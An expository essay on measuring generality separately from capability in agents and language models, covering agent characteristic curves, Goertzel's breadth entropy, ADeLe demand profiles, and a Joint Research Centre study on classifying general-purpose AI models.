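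Psychologists can estimate a *g* score for one person, but the score doesn't show how evenly that person performs across tasks. Hernández-Orallo (2018) gives an example in *I.G*, a set of working notes behind the 2021 paper. One agent scores 0.85, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.75 on five tasks, and another scores 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Both average 0.8, but the first seems more general.

If the tasks are equally hard, agents' generality can be compared by how much their scores vary. The variance is 0.002 for the even agent and 0.16 for the uneven one. When some tasks are harder than others, uneven scores don't necessarily mean less generality. A child who does every easy sum correctly and fails every hard one has very uneven results, but no gaps within what the child can do.

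Individual generality can still produce *g*. If every member of a population solved all questions up to a personal limit of difficulty and none beyond it, their scores would correlate positively. Hernández-Orallo calculates that if the limits and the difficulties follow the same normal distribution, the average correlation is about 0.47 between single questions and above 0.99 between tests made by grouping the questions at random. However, a strong correlation doesn't imply that the individuals are general. If agents failed questions at random, regardless of difficulty, and some failed a larger share than others, test scores would also correlate strongly, even though every agent would miss easy questions as often as hard ones. A dominant factor among language models is therefore weak evidence that any one of them is general.

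### Goertzel's intellectual breadth

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave generality a measure of its own. His paper *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) first replaces Legg and Hutter's weights with ones that reflect the goals and environments an agent is likely to meet. A further version divides the agent's performance by the resources it consumes. This combines performance and efficiency in a single number, so an agent that half-succeeds with one unit of computation scores higher than an agent that fully succeeds with four.

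He also proposes a separate "degree of generality". *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), his later survey, calls it intellectual breadth and describes it as largely independent of how capable the agent is. A context here is an environment, a goal and a period of time. For each context $c$, let $x_c$ be the agent's performance per unit of resources and $w_c$ the weight of the context. In simplified notation, the measure is

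$$p_c = \frac{w_c x_c}{\sum_{c'} w_{c'} x_{c'}}, \qquad \text{breadth} = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

The quantity on the right is an entropy, which is high when the agent's competence is spread evenly across contexts and zero when it is all in one context. With eight equally weighted contexts, an agent with $x_c = 0.9$ in all of them has a breadth of 3 bits. An agent with $x_c = 0.1$ in all of them has the same breadth, because the division in the formula for $p_c$ removes the overall level of performance. An agent that succeeds in only one context has a breadth of 0.

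The measure does not account for how difficult the contexts are. An agent that succeeds in the four easiest contexts gets 2 bits, as does one that succeeds equally well in the four hardest. Goertzel uses "generality" and "breadth" interchangeably for this quantity, but it measures only breadth. It cannot be used to identify an agent that does hard things and fails at easy ones.

### Agent characteristic curves

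Hernández-Orallo and colleagues begin with difficulty instead. Their method needs a scale that gives each task a difficulty $h$, from 0 upwards. An agent characteristic curve plots $\psi(h)$, the agent's success rate on tasks of difficulty $h$, against $h$. Capability is the area under the curve:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh$$

If an agent solves everything up to difficulty 4 and nothing harder, its capability is 4. Equal stretches of the difficulty scale count equally, however many questions the test has in each, so capability isn't the same as the percentage of questions answered correctly.

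Generality depends on where the area lies. The moment $M$ weights each success by its difficulty, and the spread $S$ compares that moment with the lowest value it could have for the same capability:

$$M = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh, \qquad S = \sqrt{2M - \Psi^2}, \qquad \text{generality} = \frac{1}{S}$$

The table shows four agents on a scale from 0 to 8. The first three have the same capability.

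| Agent | Succeeds on | Capability $\Psi$ | Moment $M$ | Spread $S$ | Generality $1/S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Everything up to 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 | Infinite |
| Patchy | Half of the tasks at every difficulty | 4 | 16 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Inverted | Everything from 4 to 8, nothing easier | 4 | 24 | 5.66 | 0.18 |
| Modest | Everything up to 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Infinite |

The modest agent is half as capable as the patchy one but fully general. If it learned to solve everything up to 4, it would become the steady agent, doubling its capability with no change in generality. According to a theorem in the paper, any agent's capability can increase without changing its generality. Sliding the whole curve right by $k$ units and filling the gap on the left with successes adds $k$ to capability and leaves spread the same. So generality and capability can vary independently, at least by definition.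 None of the formulas include parameters or training compute.

For any curve that never rises, the spread $S$ equals the standard deviation of the difficulty at which the agent begins to fail. One can picture the pool as many strands of tasks, each running from easy to hard. The steady agent begins to fail at 4 on every strand, while the patchy agent might fail immediately on half of them and never on the other half. Both agents average 4 and differ only in the variation around it.

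Because $1/S$ is infinite for a perfectly general agent, the experiments use a normalised version that runs from −1 to 1. It compares an agent's spread with that of a patchy agent of the same capability on a test that ends at difficulty $q$:

$$x = \frac{S^2}{\Psi(q-\Psi)} - 1, \qquad \gamma = -\operatorname{sign}(x)\sqrt{|x|}$$

The steady and modest agents get $\gamma = 1$, the patchy agent gets 0 and the inverted agent gets −1. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call an agent with a negative score "abstruse". The published formula has a plain square root, which is not a real number for agents that do better on easy tasks, so the sign has to stay outside the root.

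The normalised score is also fairer to agents that make occasional errors. Suppose one agent reaches difficulty 4 and another reaches difficulty 16, and each fails a random 1% of the tasks within its reach. Their spreads are 0.40 and 1.59, so by the plain measure the stronger agent is only a quarter as general, even though both have the same error rate. If each takes a test whose maximum difficulty is twice its own reach, they have the same $\gamma$.

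High generality makes an agent predictable. If a fully general agent solves one task, it also solves every easier one, so a tester can find its limit with a few well-chosen questions. Of two fully general agents, the more capable one solves everything the other does. The patchy agent, by contrast, may solve a task of difficulty 7 and fail one of difficulty 1. Burden and Hernández-Orallo rely on this predictability in expecting generality to make systems safer in some respects.

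### What a limited budget favours

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest scarce resources as a reason a real system would be general. Suppose an agent has 10 units of some resource and faces eight tasks, which require 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8 units to solve. If every task gives the same reward, the agent should solve as many as it can. The first four tasks require exactly 10 units, and any other four would require more. The agent therefore does best by solving tasks 1 to 4 and nothing harder, which gives a fully general curve if difficulty is defined as the amount of the resource a task requires.

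With 15 units the agent adds task 5, with 21 it adds task 6, and with 36 it can solve all eight. More resources let it solve harder tasks while it still solves all the easier ones. (A budget of 11 leaves one unit over, so the agent could swap task 4 for task 5 without changing the number it solves.) If tasks exist at every difficulty, not only at whole numbers, the moment $M$ is the total resources needed to solve everything the agent can solve. The best capability for a budget $B$ is then $\sqrt{2B}$, so an agent needs four times the budget to double its capability.

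Spread then measures wasted effort. Reaching capability $\Psi$ takes at least $\Psi^2/2$ units of effort, and $S^2$ is twice the amount an agent uses beyond that. The steady agent in the table uses 8 units, the patchy agent 16 and the inverted agent 24, all for a capability of 4. The same reasoning applies to improvements. In an example from Hernández-Orallo, an agent that already solves everything up to difficulty 10 has about 10.5 more units to use. It can learn everything between difficulties 10 and 11, which adds 1.0 to its capability, or specialise in a tenth of the tasks between 10 and 17.6, which adds only 0.76.

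The conclusion depends on the rewards. Suppose that each task's reward is the square of its cost, so that task 8 has a reward of 64 and task 1 a reward of 1. Tasks 1 to 4 now earn 30 in total. Tasks 8 and 2 also cost 10 units but earn 68, more than any other set within the budget, so the same agent should now specialise in these two. If each task occupies one unit of the difficulty scale, the agent's normalised generality is then about −0.41.

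The difference comes from the reward per unit of effort, which falls with difficulty when all rewards are equal and rises with difficulty when rewards are squares. Between these cases, when reward is exactly proportional to effort, every set of tasks that uses up the budget is equally good. The frequency of tasks has the same effect as their reward, because a task that comes up ten times as often is worth ten times as much. Hernández-Orallo accepts that specialising is better when certain hard tasks are especially likely. Scarcity favours generality only when easy tasks are worth more per unit of effort. That may not be true of commercial AI, since a customer may pay a great deal for one hard problem and almost nothing for a hundred easy ones.

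The budget also treats every task as if it needed its own solution, and there are far too many tasks for that. If difficulty is the length in bits of the shortest solution, there can be $2^h$ different solutions at difficulty $h$. Hernández-Orallo calculates that storing all of them up to difficulty $\Psi$ takes $(\Psi-1)2^{\Psi+1}+2$ bits, which is about 18,000 bits for a capability of 10 and 40 million for a capability of 20. A system that learns can avoid this storage, but it has to search for solutions instead. He puts the expected search at $2^{\Psi/2}$ steps, or about 1,000 for a capability of 20. That is the search time for a task of average difficulty. The average search time over all difficulties is about 76,000 steps, because the hardest tasks take far longer. Generality at a high level of capability therefore requires a lot of storage or search time, and a system that reuses machinery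 across tasks, as Musslick and Cohen describe, has a large advantage.

A simulation in the same notes shows how selection could make capability and generality correlate. Hernández-Orallo generated 200 agents with random results on 200 tasks, and their capability and generality were initially uncorrelated (−0.01). Keeping only the more capable agents hardly changed the correlation (0.08). Keeping only those that used less than twice the minimum effort for their capability raised it to 0.39, and applying both filters raised it to 0.62. Filtering on wasted effort is nearly the same as filtering on spread, so the simulation illustrates the arithmetic more than it explains how animals or AI systems developed.

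### What the experiments found

Psychologists have long asked whether more capable agents tend to be more general in practice. Spearman found that test scores correlated at 0.47 on average in a group of normal ability and 0.78 in a group of low ability. He concluded that *g* matters less as ability rises, which psychologists call the law of diminishing returns. If something similar were true of individuals, more capable agents would be less general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues looked for this pattern by correlating capability with normalised generality in several groups of people, animals and machines.

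In the largest human experiment, 496 people attempted 23 mazes. Each maze was a lattice with yellow dots, and a person succeeded by finding a route that collected as many dots as possible. Difficulty depended on features such as the maze's size and the density of the dots. The correlation between capability and generality was 0.03, so a person's capability was practically useless for predicting their generality. Average generality was a modest 0.31, and about 13% of the participants were abstruse, meaning that they failed more on easy mazes than on hard ones. Some of them may have used strategies that suit only certain mazes, such as always heading for the nearest dots. No single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance in this group, yet some individuals were very general, which an analysis of *g* could not have revealed. The near-zero correlation should be treated with some caution,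 because 23 mazes give only a rough estimate of one person's spread, and such noise tends to weaken correlations.

The letter-series experiment reused the results of 48 people who had continued or completed sequences of letters. It measured difficulty with Levin's *Kt*, which comes from computer science. *Kt* is the smallest sum of a program's length and the logarithm of its running time, among all programs that produce the answer. Although *Kt* is not based on psychology, people failed more often as it rose. Their average generality was 0.45. Generality had a correlation of 0.36 with capability, so in this experiment the more capable people did tend to be more general.

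Twelve computer programs took the same test, and adding their results lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.32. Two of the programs looked for arithmetic progressions. Their capabilities were high, between 11 and 12, but they were less general than most of the people because they solved some difficult series of that type and failed simple series of other types. These two programs are the paper's clearest evidence that a real system can be capable without being general. Another program, MagicHaskeller, was not designed for letter series and was near the middle of the human group on both measures.

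In the object-recognition experiment, the correlation was 0.92. A participant saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two clear pictures showed the same object. Difficulty depended on how much the picture was distorted. The data covered eight groups, with 1,472 people pooled as one group, five macaque monkeys pooled as another, and six artificial neural networks counted separately. People were both the most capable and the most general. But Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that the design alone might have produced the correlation, because the test covered only a small range of difficulties and each result was an average over many trials. The correlation also rests on only eight points. Later in the paper they attribute it to pressure on resources, which is hard to reconcile with their warning.

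Across the paper's thirteen comparisons, which include rats, orangutans, chess programs and video-game players, the median correlation between capability and generality is about 0.1, and ten of the correlations are positive. (The figures for one chess tournament are probably a copying error, because they are identical to those for the letter series and contradict the description of that tournament.) This evidence counts against a general law that capable agents must be less general, but it doesn't establish that capability and generality rise together. Most of the samples are small or come from a narrow kind of task.

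### Choosing the difficulty scale

All of these numbers depend on the difficulty scale, which people can reasonably disagree about. Hernández-Orallo notes that stretching the scale changes capability even if the order of the tasks stays the same. The change can be drastic, as the next table shows for three of the agents from the earlier example when each difficulty is squared or replaced by its square root.

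| Agent | Original scale | Squared | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady (everything up to 4) | 4 | 16 | 2.00 |
| Patchy (half of everything) | 4 | 32 | 1.41 |
| Inverted (only the harder half) | 4 | 48 | 0.83 |

The inverted agent is three times as capable as the steady one on the squared scale but less than half as capable on the square-root scale, even though the agents and the order of the tasks are the same. Generality is less sensitive to the choice of scale at the extremes, since a curve with no gaps still has none however the scale is stretched, and a flat curve stays flat. For curves in between, the generality score can change.

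Another problem with real data is that two reasonable difficulty scales can put the same tasks in different orders. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues examined 419 machine-learning programs that had sorted 150 iris flowers into three species by petal and sepal measurements. One scale rated a flower as difficult if the flowers most similar to it belonged to other species. On that scale, the correlation between capability and generality was −0.32. Another scale counted how many yes-or-no questions a decision tree needed to classify the flower, and the correlation was 0.11. The most capable program was a neural network on one scale and a much simpler linear method on the other.

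Low generality can therefore mean that the agent has gaps, or that the scale doesn't describe what is difficult for that agent. In an experiment with ten rats, each rat had to tell a new smell from ones it had met before, with up to 72 smells. Researchers usually assume that the task gets harder as the number of smells to remember grows, but the rats' curves were almost flat. By the metric, most of the rats were not very general. A simpler reading is that the number of smells wasn't what limited them, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues take the result as a reason to doubt the assumption. The same problem arises with a pocket calculator, which can multiply ten-digit numbers but can't name a colour. It looks like an extreme case of the inverted agent on a scale based on human performance, but multiplication is easy on a scale based on computing steps.

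One way to settle on a scale is to define difficulty as the resources a task needs, as *Kt* does. This brings resources back into a definition that had seemed free of them, but only as a property of the task, because *Kt* counts what the best solution requires and not what a particular agent uses. The definition is still independent of an agent's scale, so a huge model and a tiny one that solve the same problems have the same curve, capability and generality. It does depend on the reference machine, since *Kt* varies with the machine that runs the program. Hernández-Orallo argues that this dependence does less damage than in Legg and Hutter's measure, because a change of machine shifts difficulties by a limited number of bits instead of multiplying weights by a large factor. The shift matters less for more capable agents, but it can still affect results for weak ones.

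### Ceilings and missing domains

A test without hard enough questions makes agents look more general than they are. For example, an agent might solve everything up to difficulty 4, then succeed less and less often until it fails everything at 12. Its capability is 8 and its spread is 2.31. If the hardest question on the test has a difficulty of 8, the tester sees only the first half of the decline and measures a spread of 1.29. A stronger agent, whose decline runs from 8 to 16, answers every question correctly and appears perfectly general. On such a test, stronger agents look more general simply because they are stronger, which may have happened with object recognition.

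Psychologists have had the same trouble with Spearman's law. Hernández-Orallo describes an experiment by Fogarty and Stankov in which the abler group received harder problems and the less able group easier ones. The diminishing returns disappeared, and the abler group's scores even correlated more strongly. He and his colleagues therefore recommend tests that range from problems every agent can solve to problems none can. Test designers usually leave out such extremes, because a question that everyone gets right or everyone gets wrong doesn't help rank anyone. Guessing also distorts the results. An agent that knows nothing still gets half of all two-choice questions right, so unless the tester corrects for luck, its curve never falls to zero and its capability grows with the length of the test.

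Even with a good scale and a long enough test, generality does not measure breadth, because the curve pools all tasks of the same difficulty. The patchy agent might have an even chance of success on every question, or it might be perfect at chemistry and hopeless at history, and its spread is 4 either way. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues see some advantage in this, because nobody has to define the boundaries between subjects in advance. For safety, though, it matters which half of the tasks the agent can do. Generality is also relative to the pool of tasks, so an AI system specialised for an intelligence test can be fully general within that test and useless at everything else, as Hernández-Orallo notes.

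The curve also doesn't show how an agent achieves its results. A large collection of narrow programs, with a switch that sends each task to the right one, could be as general as a single learning system. The experiments measured what agents could already do, not how quickly they could learn, so two systems with identical curves may differ greatly in how soon they could take on a new kind of task. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues think that tasks designed around learning could extend the method. Separate curves for separate abilities would partly address the problem of breadth. ADeLe, a later method that rates each task on several scales of difficulty, takes roughly this approach.

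## Whether generality comes apart from scale in language models

If an agent fails half the tasks, a single difficulty curve can't show which half. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, avoid this problem by drawing a separate curve for each of 18 abilities. They call the method ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels", and Hernández-Orallo is one of its designers. A later study applied ADeLe scores to the question of which of fifteen language models should count as general. Some small models scored about as evenly across a few abilities as models many times their size. The significance of this result depends on which abilities count and on what one step of the scale represents.

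### How ADeLe measures ability

ADeLe first rates what each test question demands, using 18 rubrics that Zhou and colleagues wrote. Eleven cover general abilities such as attention, verbal comprehension and logical reasoning, five cover knowledge of different fields, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes to complete. Each rubric runs from level 0, where the question makes no such demand, to level 5 and above, with three example questions for each level. In a well-known puzzle, Sally looks for her marble where she left it because she doesn't know that Anne has moved it. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

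OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, which produced almost 290,000 ratings. As a check, five people rated a sample of questions and then agreed on a single rating for each. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with these agreed ratings.

A language model then answers the questions, and the researchers plot its success rate against the level of each demand. A question that needs little chemistry may still need a lot of logic, so at each level they leave out questions that demand more of any other ability. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the points. The model's ability is the level at which this curve crosses 50%. An ability of 4 means that the model answers about half of the questions correctly at level 4 and more than half at level 3.

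Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. For knowledge of natural science, the filter leaves 3,785 questions. The model gets 62% right, and its ability is 4.3. Repeating each of the 699 questions at level 5 another 500 times would make the test harder and lower the model's accuracy to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. The ability score also uses only that model's answers, so unlike a score from factor analysis, it stays the same when other models are added to the comparison.

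An ADeLe ability score is close to capability in Hernández-Orallo's earlier metric, because the 50% point of an S-shaped curve is roughly the area under it. But the score leaves out the curve's spread, which determines generality. Suppose one model passes 90% of questions at level 3 and 10% at level 5, while another passes 73% and 27%. Both have an ability of 4, but the first has a spread of about 0.8 and the second about 1.8, so the first is more than twice as general by the earlier metric. The spread can still be read from the curves. In the supplement to the *Nature* version of their paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) write that generality can be properly distinguished from capability only when capabilities are defined against demands or difficulties, and that ADeLe profiles could serve this purpose.

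### The Joint Research Centre study

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of "general-purpose" AI models, which it defines partly by their "significant generality". The European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked outside experts how to measure generality, and *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposed using ADeLe.

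They began with a list of 14 cognitive abilities and kept the four domains they thought most relevant: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. Two of the domains have two parts each, so each model gets six scores. The data came from Zhou and colleagues' tests of 15 models, none newer than early 2025. The models include OpenAI models from the early Babbage-002 to o1, five Llama models, and four small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model.

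Burden and colleagues combined each model's scores in three ways. The arithmetic mean lets a strong domain make up for a weak one. The harmonic mean penalises weak domains heavily, and the geometric mean falls between the two. Scores of 2 and 6 have an arithmetic mean of 4 and a harmonic mean of 3, while two scores of 4 give 4 for both. The ratio of the harmonic mean to the arithmetic mean is therefore a rough measure of how evenly a model performs across the domains.

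The next table gives this ratio for nine of the models. The last two columns are calculated from the published means. The final column estimates the standard deviation of each model's scores, which is roughly $\sqrt{A(A-H)}$, where $A$ is the arithmetic mean and $H$ the harmonic mean.

| Model | Parameters | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Harmonic ÷ arithmetic | Standard deviation, in levels |
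|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage-002 | 1.3 billion | 0.57 | 0.43 | 75% | 0.3 |
| Davinci-002 | 175 billion | 0.90 | 0.77 | 86% | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 1.61 | 1.56 | 97% | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 3.73 | 3.70 | 99% | 0.3 |
| R1-distilled 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 2.85 | 2.81 | 99% | 0.3 |
| R1-distilled 32B | 32 billion | 4.40 | 4.34 | 99% | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | Not given | 3.90 | 3.84 | 98% | 0.5 |
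| o1-mini | Not given | 4.44 | 4.40 | 99% | 0.4 |
| o1 | Not given | 5.33 | 5.19 | 97% | 0.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter distilled model scored higher than GPT-4o and higher than a Llama model with more than twelve times as many parameters. The smallest distilled model was far less capable than all three, but its scores were just as even, as measured by the ratio. Within the Llama family, the average score more than doubled between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, while the ratio rose only from 97% to 99%. So across these domains, larger models were more capable but hardly more even.

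The two models with low ratios, Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, are poor evidence that weak models are uneven. Their developers had not trained them to follow instructions, and Zhou and colleagues note that the models often repeat the question instead of answering it. Davinci-002 has 175 billion parameters, so size didn't make up for the lack of instruction training.

### Which models count as general

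Burden and colleagues then tested what would happen if a model had to reach a given average to count as general. They tried thresholds from 1 to 5 in steps of a quarter of a level. According to their table of means, the choice of average would not have changed the verdict on any of the fifteen models at any of these thresholds. The height of the threshold changed a great deal:

| Threshold | Models that count as general |
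|---|---|
| 2.5 | 10 |
| 3.0 | 8 |
| 3.5 | 8 |
| 4.0 | 4 |
| 4.5 | 1 |

The four models that pass at 4.0 are o1, o1-mini and the two largest distilled models. Burden and colleagues favour a threshold around this level because it seems to match what users and experts would intuitively call general-purpose, and they give GPT-4o as an example of a model that meets it. But GPT-4o averages 3.90 in their table, so it narrowly fails at 4.0, while two much smaller distilled models pass.

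They also tried requiring a minimum score in anywhere from one domain to all six, including the subdomains. This choice did matter, since requiring one more or one fewer domain could change the status of several models with similar averages. GPT-4o, for example, averages just below 4.0 and its scores vary by about half a level, so it must reach 4.0 in some domains and miss it in others. Burden and colleagues suggest requiring the minimum in perhaps three of four domains, so that one weak domain doesn't disqualify an otherwise general model.

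All of these rules classify models mainly by capability. The smallest distilled model performs as evenly across domains as the 32-billion-parameter one, but it fails the 3.0 pass mark because its average is 2.85. An average over domains, even a harmonic one, can't identify a weak all-rounder as general. That may suit a law that requires competent performance, but it means the study's pass marks can't show whether generality depends on scale. The ratios are more relevant to that question.

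### What a level means

o1 looks almost as even as the other recent models by ratio, but its scores vary about three times as much as Llama 405B's when measured in levels. Babbage-002 has the worst ratio in the study but one of the smallest standard deviations. A gap of half a level is large relative to an average of 0.57 but small relative to an average of 5.33, so which models count as uneven depends on the measure.

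The right measure depends on how the levels relate to difficulty. Ratios between levels would make sense if level 4 were twice as demanding as level 2. But Burden and colleagues propose calibrating the scale against people, so that about one person in 10 can do a task at level 1, one in 100 at level 2 and so on. On that scale, going up half a level always cuts the number of people who can succeed to about a third, whether the model is weak or strong. The standard deviation in levels would then be the better measure, and o1, the most capable model, would be the least even.

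The scores in the study do not have this calibration. Calibrating the top of the scale would be hard, because at level 5 a researcher would need to test about 100,000 randomly chosen people to expect one success. Burden and colleagues suggest measuring the middle levels and extrapolating, or recruiting people who are likely to do well. Until someone does this, the only reason to treat a score of 4 in logic as equal to a 4 in verbal expression is that the rubric writers intended them to be equal.

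The unusually large variation in o1's scores may also be partly an artefact of the curve fitting. The battery has few questions at level 5 and labels everything harder "5+", so an average of 5.33 relies on extending the fitted curves beyond most of the data. Small errors in the fit could increase the differences between o1's scores.

### Does the small model's score come apart from scale?

The 32-billion-parameter model was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and a distilled model counts as small only if one leaves out its teacher's training. The result shows that a small model can hold and use these abilities, but not that anyone could have produced them with a small amount of training from scratch.

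The comparison with Llama 405B also confounds size with reasoning. The distilled models, like o1, write out intermediate steps before they answer (chain-of-thought), which Llama 405B and GPT-4o did not do in the tests. Part of the small model's advantage may come from using more inference compute on each question, which is another kind of scale. A fairer test would compare models of different sizes within one family. In the distilled family, the average rises from 2.85 at 1.5 billion parameters to 4.40 at 32 billion, so size still matters for capability even when every model writes out its reasoning and has the same teacher.

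Burden and colleagues also plot abilities against training compute, but their compute figures can't be right for the largest models. The axis ends near $10^{22}$ FLOP. By the report's own formula of six operations per parameter per token, that would be enough to train a 405-billion-parameter model on only about 4 billion tokens. Evo 2, which has a tenth as many parameters, has a training corpus over 2,000 times as large. Training Llama 405B on even one trillion tokens would take $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, 240 times the value at the end of the axis. The parameter counts are more reliable, but they don't show how long developers trained each model.

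The Joint Research Centre study's choice of domains probably also favours small models, because it covers logic and mathematics but leaves out knowledge and spatial reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge scores depend mostly on a model's size and are lower in small and distilled models. Chain-of-thought models, however, did better at logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds, even when they were distilled models with as few as 7 billion parameters. (The result for other minds is tentative, since it rests on only about 300 questions.) Distillation worked less well for reasoning about space and physical objects, which may need both chain-of-thought and size. If the Joint Research Centre study had included knowledge and spatial reasoning, the small distilled models' scores would probably have looked less even across domains.

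The choice of questions may also make a model's abilities look more even than they are. In the ADeLe battery, questions that demand a lot of abstraction usually also demand a lot of logical reasoning. The two scores therefore rest partly on the same answers, and would tend to agree even if a model were much better at one than the other. All of the questions are in text and few involve acting over many steps, so an even profile provides little evidence about abilities other than reading, reasoning and writing.

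### Whether larger models fail more predictably

The ratios measure evenness across domains, not generality in the formal sense. ADeLe provides some indirect evidence about formal generality, because a highly general model's failures should be easy to predict from the demands of a question.

For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor that uses a question's demand ratings to estimate whether the model will answer correctly. They evaluated each predictor by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the Llama family, AUROC rose steadily with size, from 0.785 at 1 billion parameters to 0.870 at 405 billion. It also rose in the distilled family, from 0.781 to 0.841.

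That looks like generality rising with scale, but there is a duller explanation. The battery has few very easy questions, so the weakest models fail almost everywhere and leave the predictor little to work with. Comparing models with similar overall accuracy mostly removes this problem:

| Model | Accuracy on the battery | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.882 |
| R1-distilled 14B | 70% | 0.828 |
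| Llama 3.1 405B | 68% | 0.870 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38% | 0.813 |
| R1-distilled 1.5B | 35% | 0.781 |

In both groups, the distilled model's failures are harder to predict than those of a larger model that performs about equally well. The distilled models may therefore have more gaps within their reach, which averages over domains would not reveal. But size may not be the cause, since distillation and chain-of-thought could each have the same effect. Predictability is also an imperfect proxy for generality. If a model were perfect at language and hopeless at mathematics, its failures would be very easy to predict from demand ratings, even though it had an enormous gap in mathematics.

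Prediction gets harder as the questions become less familiar. The average AUROC across the fifteen models, weighted towards the more accurate ones, was 0.84 for new questions from tasks the predictor had seen, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for entirely new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the research, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which isn't an accuracy and applies to new questions from familiar tasks. Its AUROC on new tasks was 0.85.

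### One factor and many abilities

Factor studies seem to contradict the idea that language models have 18 separable abilities. In Zhu's data from July 2026, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first principal component, the weighted average of scores that captures the most variation, accounted for 79.4% of the total. Zhu also describes earlier work by Ilić and Gignac, who found an average correlation of 0.73 across 591 models and twelve tests, and a general factor that correlated at about 0.6 with parameter count. Differences in size therefore accounted for only about a third of the variation in that factor (0.6² = 0.36), so even the quantity that looks most like general ability is far from a simple measure of size.

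Kearns tried to remove the effect of size by subtracting a scaling law's prediction from each score. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of it remained. Zhu did something similar with release dates, because developers rarely publish the size of frontier models. The main factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with only 96 configurations, the uncertainty range for this change ran from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5. In a subset of 58 models with known training compute, removing compute as well as date didn't reduce the share any further. Zhu suggests this is probably because newer models are also larger, so the two measures overlap.

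The number of factors also varies from study to study. Ilić and Gignac found one, Burnell and colleagues found three in 29 models, and Maimon and colleagues found eight in 60 models, using a more permissive rule for keeping factors. In a technical blog post, the ADeLe Team attributes much of this disagreement to the models and tests in each sample. If every model in a sample has an ability, or every model lacks it, it explains none of the differences between them and won't appear as a factor.

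The team also argue that it is inconsistent to say that language models have only one to three underlying capabilities and that their abilities are jagged. This part of their argument is weaker, because a strong common factor is compatible with any amount of jaggedness. Suppose three models each score 6 on knowledge, 4 on planning and 2 on reasoning about objects. Three others score 5, 3 and 1, and three more score 4, 2 and 0. One factor explains every difference between these nine models, because a model that is one point better at anything is one point better at everything. Yet each model scores four points higher on knowledge than on reasoning about objects.

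Some of the correlation may also come from the tests. The ADeLe Team compared what 14 benchmarks are supposed to measure with what their questions demand, and gave nine a validity score of zero. A test of logical reasoning may also require specialist knowledge, and a test of knowledge may require logic. Scores on two such tests will correlate even if the underlying abilities don't, since a model needs both abilities to do well on either.

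### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the AGI percentage

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, assumes that a single capability underlies a model's benchmark results. It uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which jointly estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. If some models have been tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one, their results link the two, so the method can place old and new models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The estimates don't use dates or training compute, but estimated capability still rose linearly over time. This makes the index useful for tracking overall progress, but it can't show whether a model became more general, because it gives each model only one score.

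The ADeLe Team object that the scale is also unstable, since a model's position depends on the other models and benchmarks in the collection, which change every few months. Their own method avoids this by fixing the levels in advance, but those levels depend on the judgement of the people who wrote the rubrics and on the language model that applies the rubrics.

*A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, treats general intelligence as a profile of abilities. As the ADeLe Team describe it, the paper takes its categories from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard psychological classification of human abilities, and calculates a percentage from them. The percentage can hide gaps that are visible in the separate categories. The team's main criticism is that the paper has no general scales of difficulty, so its scores can't predict how a model will do on a new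 task. They similarly criticise the capability indicators of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, because experts assign AI systems a level on each indicator without deriving it from test results.

### Profiles of newer models

The clearest 2026 evidence of uneven abilities comes from Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*. They applied ADeLe's approach, with their own rubrics, to 19,535 questions from 22 benchmarks. After dropping two abilities that the raters couldn't score consistently and merging those that tended to occur together, they had eight dimensions. They tested six models from Google and OpenAI, the most capable of which was Gemini 3.1 Pro.

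All six models had similar strengths and weaknesses. Their average scores were 5.59 for factual memory, 4.08 for social cognition and 4.02 for language, but only 1.99 for planning, 1.22 for instrumental reasoning (working out how to use objects and actions to reach a goal) and 0.29 for keeping track of objects. Scores varied much more between abilities than between models, as in the example of the nine models. These scores can't be compared with those of the Joint Research Centre study, which used a different scale.

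The gaps are probably smaller than they look. On average, the models correctly answered 59% of questions that needed factual memory and 46% of those that needed object tracking. Most of the difference between 5.59 and 0.29 comes from the statistical model, which assumes that the weakest relevant ability largely determines whether an answer is right, so failures lower its estimates of some abilities more than others. Prunty and colleagues found that the method recovered the profiles of twenty simulated agents well, but the simulation used the same assumption. They also found that the data did not separate the three weakest abilities well from the others. They don't assume that level 4 in one ability is as hard as level 4 in another, so the profile's shape depends partly on the rubrics.

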